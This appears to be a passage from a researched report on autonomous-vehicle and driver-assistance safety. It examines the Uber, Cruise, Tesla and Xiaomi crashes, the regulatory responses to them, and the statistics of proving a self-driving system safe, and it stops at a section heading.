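The best evidence that Uber was rushing at the time of the crash comes from the press. Within a week of the crash, the New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had reported an average of almost 5,600 miles in California. The comparison is rough because companies count interventions differently and drive on different roads. The newspaper also described pressure at Uber to start a driverless service by the end of 2018 and to impress the new chief executive, who planned to visit in April.

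Other evidence came from a lawsuit in which Waymo accused Uber of using its trade secrets. The companies settled in February 2018, a month before the crash. The court record included messages from 2016 in which Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who went on to lead Uber's programme, told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, that they were in a race and had to win. The messages are strong evidence of how Uber's leaders thought in 2016 but much weaker evidence about the crash, because both men had lost those jobs by July 2017, before Uber switched to one operator per car.

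Uber's explanation for that switch is the most direct link between speed and safety, since more cars meant faster testing. But a firm without rivals might also want more test data from the same staff, and the NTSB identified no deadline or competitor as a cause. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg said he thought Uber had dropped the second person because the tests were going so well, which would make the decision overconfident. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 13 miles between interventions, although a company can be pleased with its progress while still far behind its rivals.

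Uber was also not rushing in every respect. In November 2017 it stopped carrying passengers in its test cars to concentrate on development. There is fairly good evidence that Uber's team felt pressed for time, but only circumstantial evidence that this pressure led to the crash.

More time would probably have fixed the software. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing, the software kept an object's previous positions after its class changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second pause and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, a version of the software from September 2018 identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself, and it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, but the repairs clearly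 required only a few months of ordinary engineering.

Fixing the other failures depended more on Uber's decisions than on extra time. Uber could have kept two people in each car, as it had before, and watched the recordings from the cameras it already had. A year's delay with the same lone operator might even have made supervision worse, because a more reliable car gives the operator less reason to pay attention. The exception was a full safety management system, which takes years to build. Uber started work on one only after someone died, and in 2019 it expected to need four or five years.

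### The second movement in San Francisco

Cruise had gone further than Uber by removing the operator. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. By October 2023, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. These figures come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with one of its regulators and made public.

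On the evening of 2 October, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the light. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her, an impact Cruise called unavoidable, and stopped.

The software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, although the car had hit the woman head-on, and began to pull over with her pinned underneath, as Fortune (2024) reported. The car dragged her about 20 feet, severely injuring her. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is very dangerous when someone is under the car. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues that the car stopped after 20 feet because it had detected interference with a tyre. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet or a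 full block, looking for a safe place to stop.

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona gave the car no input until it had come to its final stop. A driver on board might have kept the car still after hitting a person, but the Cruise car's software had to detect by itself, within seconds, that the usual procedure had become dangerous.

### What Cruise told people

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved again after hitting the woman. More than 100 employees, including some of those who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company began to brief officials that day.

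Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and to answer any questions. Nobody intended to mention the dragging unless an official asked. Poor internet connections then interrupted the video in several meetings, so different people received very different accounts.

| Who | What Cruise told or showed them |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, on 3 October |
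| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | An interrupted video with no mention of the dragging, then the full video by upload the same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the driverless permit | A video whose content the two sides dispute, with no mention of the dragging, then the full video by upload on 13 October |
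| Reporters | A shorter video that left out the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately |

Cruise kept giving reporters that statement for hours after its leaders learned it was false. The leaders were preoccupied with correcting the first news stories, which had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. They decided not to revise their own account because they feared more bad publicity.

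Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse than the meetings, because a bad connection can't explain what the reports left out. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, and a week later it filed a second report saying it had nothing to add. A paralegal drafted both with little supervision from the company's lawyers. Cruise included the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

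The DMV had already suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October for two reasons. The car's behaviour suggested that others in the fleet might also respond unsafely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had made the danger harder to judge by not telling the department about the car's second movement.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which it would hardly have done if it had been trying to hide the dragging. But a Cruise lawyer preparing for the NHTSA meeting had called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and still nobody raised it. Some employees later recalled colleagues' relief that the DMV had not noticed. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators.

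The federal settlements make Quinn Emanuel's charitable account much less plausible for Cruise's written reports, though it is still plausible for the interrupted video calls. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. In return, the prosecutors deferred the criminal case.

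### Pressure to expand at Cruise

Cruise wanted to grow quickly. In 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, and Cruise later set a target of $1 billion for 2025. In its annual report for 2022, GM wrote that Cruise's goal was to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric" for expansion. Cruise had begun work on services in Phoenix and Austin and was exploring Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

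The head of the DMV was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October, the day after the crash, to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco. Cruise's staff had to explain the worst crash in the company's history to an official whose department could approve or block its growth. Two weeks later, a Cruise employee told colleagues that the DMV wanted to resolve the crash before discussing the company's "ramp up plan". The planned expansion gave Cruise's staff a motive to keep quiet about the dragging, though this doesn't prove it was their reason.

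The same afternoon, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it. They thought one crash did not justify a shutdown, given the fleet's overall record, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise's leaders now knew of a specific fault that could make a car drag someone, and they kept the cars running. In California, they did so until the DMV intervened three weeks later.

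This is the clearest example in either case of a company knowingly accepting a risk. It doesn't prove recklessness, because a fault that shows up once in five million miles may do less harm than the human drivers who would replace the robotaxis. But the car had failed the first time it hit a pedestrian, so Cruise had no record of safe behaviour in that situation to weigh against the failure. Quinn Emanuel did not report that Vogt or West mentioned rivals or revenue when they made the decision. There is strong evidence that Cruise was under pressure to expand, moderate evidence that this pressure shaped its handling of the crash, and very little evidence that it caused the software fault.

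Cruise corrected that fault fairly quickly, recalling all 950 of its cars in November 2023 to change how the software responded after a collision. But a few more months of ordinary driving before the launch would probably not have revealed the problem, because the situation was so rare. Extra time would have helped only if engineers had used it to ask what the car should do with a person underneath it, and then tested the answer in simulation or with a dummy. Lack of time doesn't explain the failure to tell regulators, because Cruise's staff had the full video by 6:30 on the morning after the crash, before any of the briefings.

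As a result, Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. It also cut about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition in the robotaxi market.

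## Why do people die in cars that a driver is meant to supervise?

Uber paid and trained the operator of its test car in Tempe to watch the road, and she still looked away. Millions of car owners who use driver assistance do a similar job without pay or training. In the fatal crashes that US investigators have reconstructed, the software typically failed to deal with a hazard and the driver did nothing.

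### Why people stop watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable at it, but they leave people the parts they can't automate, including taking over when the machine fails. The operator must watch for hours while almost nothing goes wrong, then step in, out of practice, when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

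People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it varied. Volunteers who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all its failures.

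Something similar happens on real roads. Researchers at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, lent drivers a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. After a month, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start.

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road doesn't fully solve the problem. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for half an hour, then let it head straight for a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still crashed while looking at the obstacle, many because they expected the car to avoid it.

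Drivers also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested how long 26 people in a simulator took to resume control when the car prompted them, with no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for those who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading a magazine, and some people took more than 20 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 600 feet in six seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but often less well.

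Better software can therefore make a supervised car more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver misses one mistake in 10,000. The car crashes once every million miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses one in 50. The car now crashes every 500,000 miles. If the software made only one mistake every ten million miles, the car would be safer than at the start even with nobody watching. The dangerous period is in between, when drivers trust the system enough to pay less attention but it still needs their supervision.

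The driver may also get less warning as the software improves. Engineers can program a car to alert the driver when it detects a problem, such as a dirty camera. The mistakes that remain are increasingly those the software doesn't detect, so the driver gets no warning of them.

### Six seconds in Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in California in a Tesla Model X. He was using Autopilot, which combines lane keeping with cruise control that follows the car ahead. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

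The car was following another at about 65 mph. Just under six seconds before the impact, Autopilot steered left out of its lane and into the triangle of pavement between the highway and an exit ramp. The line on the right of the triangle had faded. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of the lane or had followed the stronger line on the left. Two seconds later, the system no longer detected a car ahead, so it sped up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, and Huang died in hospital.

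Autopilot gave no warning that it had left the lane. The car's emergency braking did not activate either, because Tesla had designed it to detect vehicles, not roadside barriers. Huang neither braked nor steered. A game was open on his phone, although the investigators couldn't tell whether he was holding it.

Huang already knew about the fault. Four days earlier, he had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost driven him into the barrier again. Records show two earlier swerves, apparently at the same place. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the car within two seconds. He could supervise the system when he was paying attention, and he knew exactly where it was likely to fail, but that wasn't enough on the morning he was distracted.

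Tesla's method of checking Huang's attention was weak. The car checked whether he was applying a slight turning force to the wheel, which reveals little about where a driver is looking. On a divided highway, above 45 mph and behind another vehicle, Autopilot waited three minutes before its first warning. At 65 mph, a car travels more than three miles in that time. The car detected no force on the wheel for 43% of the last minute of Huang's drive, but it had given no warning for 15 minutes.

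Tesla later shortened the delay, but at 90 mph its cars still took ten seconds to warn a driver, long enough to travel a quarter of a mile. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars there complied, so the longer delays in America were a design choice rather than a technical limit.

The NTSB identified Autopilot's steering and Huang's failure to respond as the probable cause, and the poor monitoring as a contributing factor. It also found that Huang would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion in front of the barrier. Another driver had survived hitting the cushion at more than 75 mph 11 days earlier, in the crash that crushed it.

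### Roads that Autopilot was not built for

Tesla told owners to use Autopilot's steering on highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. The highway in Mountain View met only some of these conditions, because of the faded line. Two other fatal crashes happened on roads that clearly fell outside them. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing the road. Nearly three years later, another did the same in Delray Beach, on a highway with more than 34 side roads and driveways within five miles.

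After Williston, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems outside the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, describing the steps they were taking. Tesla did not formally reply, but it told NTSB investigators that operating limits did not apply to Autopilot because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. Cars could already identify the type of road they were on, so Tesla could have restricted Autopilot by road type.

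Tesla's position has some logic, because an attentive driver can use ordinary cruise control on almost any road. But it makes the driver the only safeguard, and experiments had shown for decades that people are bad at supervising automation. The NTSB called the system "designed to fail" because Tesla could foresee how people would misuse it.

### What NHTSA found

NHTSA studied 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded about half, mostly because another driver was at fault or there was too little evidence, which left 467 (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024).

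In 211 of the 467 Tesla crashes, the front of the car hit something in its path. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it in 59 of these crashes, and at least ten in 19. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, the driver didn't brake or braked only in the last second. These figures show that many of the crashes were avoidable, but not how often Autopilot users watch the road, because drivers who reacted in time mostly avoided crashing and are missing from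 the data.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an outlier. Most of the rivals' names contained words like "assist" or "team", whereas "Autopilot" suggested that the car needed no driver. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then stopped steering. The rival systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design therefore discouraged drivers from touching the wheel, even though Autopilot relied on that touch to monitor them.

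NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, linked 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, to foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model with Autopilot, and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another to check whether the update worked.

### Full Self-Driving

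Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It can turn at junctions and drive on city streets, but it is still driver assistance. It is therefore closer to the dangerous middle level of automation, where the system handles most situations and leaves the driver little to do.

Federal investigators are examining several possible problems with FSD, including whether it detects when glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras and warns the driver in time. NHTSA began that inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to cover 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA 2026, opening document). This stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla's analysis found that a newer version of the detection software might have made a difference in three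 of the nine crashes, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In July 2026, NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

The agency opened another investigation in October 2025 into FSD breaking traffic laws. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to TribLive. In six of the reports, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with another vehicle. A car that has stopped properly at a light can set off again before its driver understands what it is doing, so even a brief lapse in attention can lead to a crash.

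### How many people have died?

Counts of fatal crashes measure different things. NHTSA's count of 13 includes only Autopilot crashes up to August 2023 in which misuse apparently played a role. ifeng Tech's *Fatal Accident with Tesla Driver Assistance* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the independent website TeslaDeaths.com has recorded at least 65 fatal crashes from 2013 to 2025 in which Autopilot or FSD was considered a factor. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes with suspected use of driver assistance, not all of them fatal.

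Some deaths were linked to driver assistance only when journalists compared news stories with Tesla's reports to the government. Federal rules require carmakers to report serious crashes if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. By 15 October 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* had matched nine fatal crashes to such reports, using details like the town, month and time. None of the original news stories had mentioned driver assistance. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further cases. The lists probably overlap, so adding them would count some crashes twice.

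These reports show that a system was on shortly before a crash, but not that it caused the crash. Tesla blacks out its description of almost every crash, along with the software version and whether the road was inside the system's operating domain. It says these details are confidential business information. Electrek reports that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions.

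Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a car was using Autopilot or FSD. Two of the nine crashes involved Teslas that had stopped in a freeway lane and were hit from behind. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there. But Autopilot is also designed to stop in its lane if a driver ignores every warning, so the drivers may have been asleep or ill. These explanations would suggest very different remedies, and the public reports don't distinguish between them.

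The missing details can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, but its cars have probably also driven the most miles with such systems, as Electrek acknowledges. Its cars also report many serious crashes automatically, while most rivals wait for customers to complain. NHTSA found that this did not fully explain the difference.

### The Benavides verdict

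In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had let McGee use Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for and had led drivers to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found that Tesla had sold a car with a defective design and failed to warn drivers properly. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee.

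The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation, its share of the harm, and $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation alone covers only a third of the loss, the same share that made rushing profitable in the launch game. The punitive damages would bring Tesla's total payment to nearly twice the loss. But one large award doesn't reverse a firm's incentives if most victims settle for much less or never sue.

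Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to ifeng Tech's *Tesla Ordered to Pay $240 Million* (2026, in Chinese). They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had ignored a limit in Florida law. If the court applied the three-times limit to Tesla's $43 million share, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million.

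### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that its systems prevent more crashes than they cause. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it, and a national average of one per 702,000 miles. It later used a revised method to claim "85% less crashes" for FSD, according to a June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, which questioned the evidence.

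Like comparisons of robotaxis with average drivers, these figures mix different roads and cars. Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot removes much of the difference in cars, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

The definition of a crash can matter even more. NHTSA notes that Tesla typically counts a crash only if an airbag or similar device went off. Only 18% of crashes reported to police involve an airbag going off. If Tesla's count were compared with all police-reported crashes, a car with an average crash rate would look more than five times as safe as it is.

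A fair test of whether Autopilot saves lives would compare similar cars and drivers on the same roads, use one definition of a crash, and include crashes that happen just after a driver takes over. Tesla has the data for much of this but hasn't published enough for outsiders to do the calculation. Autopilot may well save lives overall, but the published averages can't establish that. Even if it does, better driver monitoring could prevent many of the remaining deaths.

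### Did competition make the cars more dangerous?

Tesla has strong reasons to present its cars as more autonomous than they are. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that autonomous driving will determine whether the company is worth a lot of money or "basically zero", according to TTNews. In November 2025, shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, Collision Repair Mag reports. One of its targets is ten million active FSD subscriptions. This pressures the company to sell FSD quickly, but much of the pressure comes from investors and would exist even if Tesla had few rivals.

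The product names gave Tesla an advantage over carmakers that described their systems more modestly. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. Tesla dropped the name in the United States in February 2026 under pressure from the state's vehicle regulator, ifeng Tech reported. It had used the name for more than a decade.

Tesla also uses its customers to test its software. It labelled Autopilot's steering "Beta", meaning unfinished, and told drivers that the label was meant to make them more vigilant. Customers pay to use the software, and they drive on far more kinds of road than employees could. Tesla can repair faults quickly by sending updates to the whole fleet. But before the Mountain View crash, 13 attempts to update Huang's car failed because of a poor connection, and nobody knows whether the new version would have saved him.

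Competition alone can't explain these choices, because Tesla's rivals faced it too. Cadillac competed in the same market with stronger safeguards. By 2018, it had a system that used a camera to check where the driver was looking and worked only on mapped highways. Competition may have encouraged Tesla to promise more than others did, but its managers still decided to make those promises.

### China's race to equip cheap cars

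Competition had a more direct effect in China. In February 2025, the carmaker BYD said it would add its God's Eye driver assistance to almost all its models at no extra cost, including a small car priced at 69,800 yuan, or about $9,600. Geely and Chery announced similar plans within weeks. Driver assistance, which had helped to sell expensive cars, was now needed to sell cheap ones too, and firms competed to make theirs sound as capable as possible.

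On the night of 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car was driving itself at 116 km/h (72 mph) towards roadworks that had closed its lane. It had warned the driver once for inattention and once for taking her hands off the wheel. It then detected an obstacle, sounded an alert and began to brake. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit a concrete barrier within two to four seconds of the alert, at roughly 97 km/h.

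The driver reacted faster than most of the people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment but still had too little time. With better monitoring, she might have been watching the road before the alert, but the software also needed to detect the roadworks earlier. The car was the cheapest version of the SU7, which relied mainly on cameras and lacked the laser scanner fitted to more expensive versions.

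Xiaomi launched the SU7 a year before BYD started the contest that is often associated with the crash, so that contest can't explain why Xiaomi first released the system. Earlier competition in China's crowded car market may explain it.

The government responded within weeks. On 16 April, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and to stop testing unfinished driver assistance on customers. It also tightened control over software updates, which firms had been using to add or change features after a sale. In September, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to improve how the system handled rare situations. The same month, the ministry proposed a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance, planned to take effect from 2027. It would require cars to check both the driver's hands and eyes. Because the standard would apply to every manufacturer, a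 firm that added these safeguards would not have to worry about rivals saving money by leaving them out.

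## How much testing would show that a system is ready?

An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a car monitors its driver's eyes. Showing that a car will rarely kill anyone takes far longer, because even a dangerous car can drive millions of miles without a fatal crash.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a fixed probability *p* of killing someone in any given mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. A tester who has seen no deaths wants to know the highest value of *p* that is still plausible. By convention, that is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

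*e*⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an event never occurs in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. Cruise's cars drove five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, which showed only that they probably injured pedestrians less than once every 1.7 million miles.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It is not the probability that the car is safe. To calculate that probability, an analyst must also state how likely the car seemed to be safe before the test, as Bayesian methods require.

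American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A self-driving car would have to drive about 294 million miles without killing anyone to show that its death rate is no higher. Death rates tend to be lower in the first half of the year, and the full-year rate for 2025, 1.10, gives 272 million miles. The requirement has barely changed since 2016, when Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million miles from the 2013 rate of 1.09 in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

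The number of test miles required depends heavily on where the car will drive. State death rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 per 100 million vehicle miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The same calculation gives 637 million miles for Rhode Island and 188 million for New Mexico.

Safe cars can easily fail this test. A car as safe as the average human driver would kill an average of three people in 294 million miles, so it would have a 5% chance of finishing without a death. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. A test that allowed one death would need about 465 million miles. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that a serious failure may force engineers to modify the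 car and start a new test.

Proving that a car is slightly better than human drivers takes much longer. If *H* is the human death rate and *A* is the improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed simplifies to

*n* = (1 − *A*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (*A*²*H*)

The 1.645 limits the chance of calling a car safer when it is only as safe as human drivers to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising a car that really is safer. Confirming a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion, which the 100-car fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive. Because *A* is squared, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. Confirming that a car meets the popular threshold of 10% better than humans, which Koopman and Widen mention, would take about 51 billion miles.

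### When old miles stop counting

These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. But companies update their software, enter new cities and drive through changing seasons. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much earlier evidence might still show about a car's reliability after such a change. In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter, and an assessor wants to know how reliable it will be there in summer with the same software. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. The calculation uses the least favourable set of starting beliefs that fits the assessor's stated opinions.

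After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84% confident that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that confidence to only 90%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. Each winter scenario therefore counts for about an eighth as much as a summer one.

That ratio depends on the opinions chosen for the example, and the example is a fairly easy case. Weather and traffic records can support the belief that summer is no worse than winter. It is harder for an engineer to show that a new software version is no worse than the old one, because a change that repairs one fault can introduce another. A company would never finish testing if it discarded all its evidence at every update, but if it kept all of it, it might rely on millions of miles driven by software it no longer uses.

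Waymo has the largest driverless record in the United States, but dividing it by city and software version leaves much less evidence for each. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that Waymo's cars drove 116 million miles without a human driver in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and lists three software versions that appear in crash reports from that period. Only about 7 million of those miles were in Austin. Driving that distance without a death would show only that the death rate there was below 41 per 100 million miles, about 40 times the human average. Miles driven in Phoenix must be some evidence of safety in Austin, but there is no agreed way to decide how much.

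As a fast-growing company drives more, it learns more about its death rate per mile, but the number of people exposed to the remaining uncertainty grows at least as fast. A company that doubles its mileage every year will drive about as far next year as in its whole history. If nobody has died so far, the rule of three puts the upper limit on next year's expected deaths at about three, and that limit doesn't fall however long the doubling continues without a death. If mileage grows tenfold each year, the limit is about 27.

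### Making rare events common in simulation

A simulator can cover far more miles than a test fleet, but realistic simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, so most of the computing goes into safe trips. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, avoid this by making other drivers behave dangerously much more often than they really do, then correcting for the difference. The technique, called importance sampling, weights each simulated trip by *P*/*q*, where *P* is the trip's probability in normal traffic and *q* is its probability in the simulator. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million. If the simulator makes this happen on one trip in a hundred, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

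The correction works only if *P* is right. Liu and colleagues modelled normal traffic on recorded human driving and gave the simulated drivers lapses, such as briefly ignoring a nearby car. They adjusted the frequency of these lapses to match real crash statistics. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had already tuned the simulator to crash data.

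*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and failed 8 of 14 tests of specific driving skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it crashed in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe. The tests also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers then fixed the fault.

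Commercial robotaxis are probably far better than Autoware, which is popular mainly with researchers. But the result shows that simulation is most useful for identifying systems that are far from ready. Autoware would clearly not be ready even if the simulator were wrong by a factor of ten. If a car seemed 20% safer than human drivers, however, a small error in the simulator could account for the whole difference.

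The simulator also selects dangerous moments by estimating when a human driver would crash. It may therefore leave out situations that are easy for people but hard for software, like the bus advertisement with a singer's face in Arnold and Toner's story. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed engineers and managers at nine companies in six countries, who described further gaps. Shadows, reflections and sensor quirks are hard to simulate, and software can behave differently after engineers adapt it to a car's computer. The interviewees had ways to add scenarios but no established way to tell when they had enough.

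### Replays, test tracks and human interventions

Engineers can also start from a real crash and simulate what different software would have done, as Uber and Volvo did after the Tempe crash. But the engineers have to guess how other people would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. Most recorded crashes also involve human drivers, so a car could avoid all of them and still crash in new ways. For example, Cruise's software pulled a car over with a woman underneath it, a failure that no collection of human crashes would have contained.

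Test tracks use real sensors and brakes, but testers can stage only a limited number of events. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving on a track in two kinds of situation, and it passed both. Their simulated test of how a car responds when another cuts in has 36 cases. If these were random trials, 36 passes would show only that the failure rate was below about 8%. Liu and colleagues justify a stronger conclusion by assuming that a car that handles one case will also handle similar ones. This assumption is reasonable for brakes but riskier for neural networks, which can fail after a small change in their input.

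One advantage of counting human interventions is that they are much more common than crashes. But as Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a safe outcome after a supervisor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone must reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on the model they use. A company can also reduce its count by telling supervisors to wait longer before they take over, even though this makes the test more dangerous.

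Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that the software failed, and not how, analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Such a log would count one error for a safety monitor that brakes needlessly and one error for a monitor that fails to brake for a pedestrian, although the consequences are very different.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

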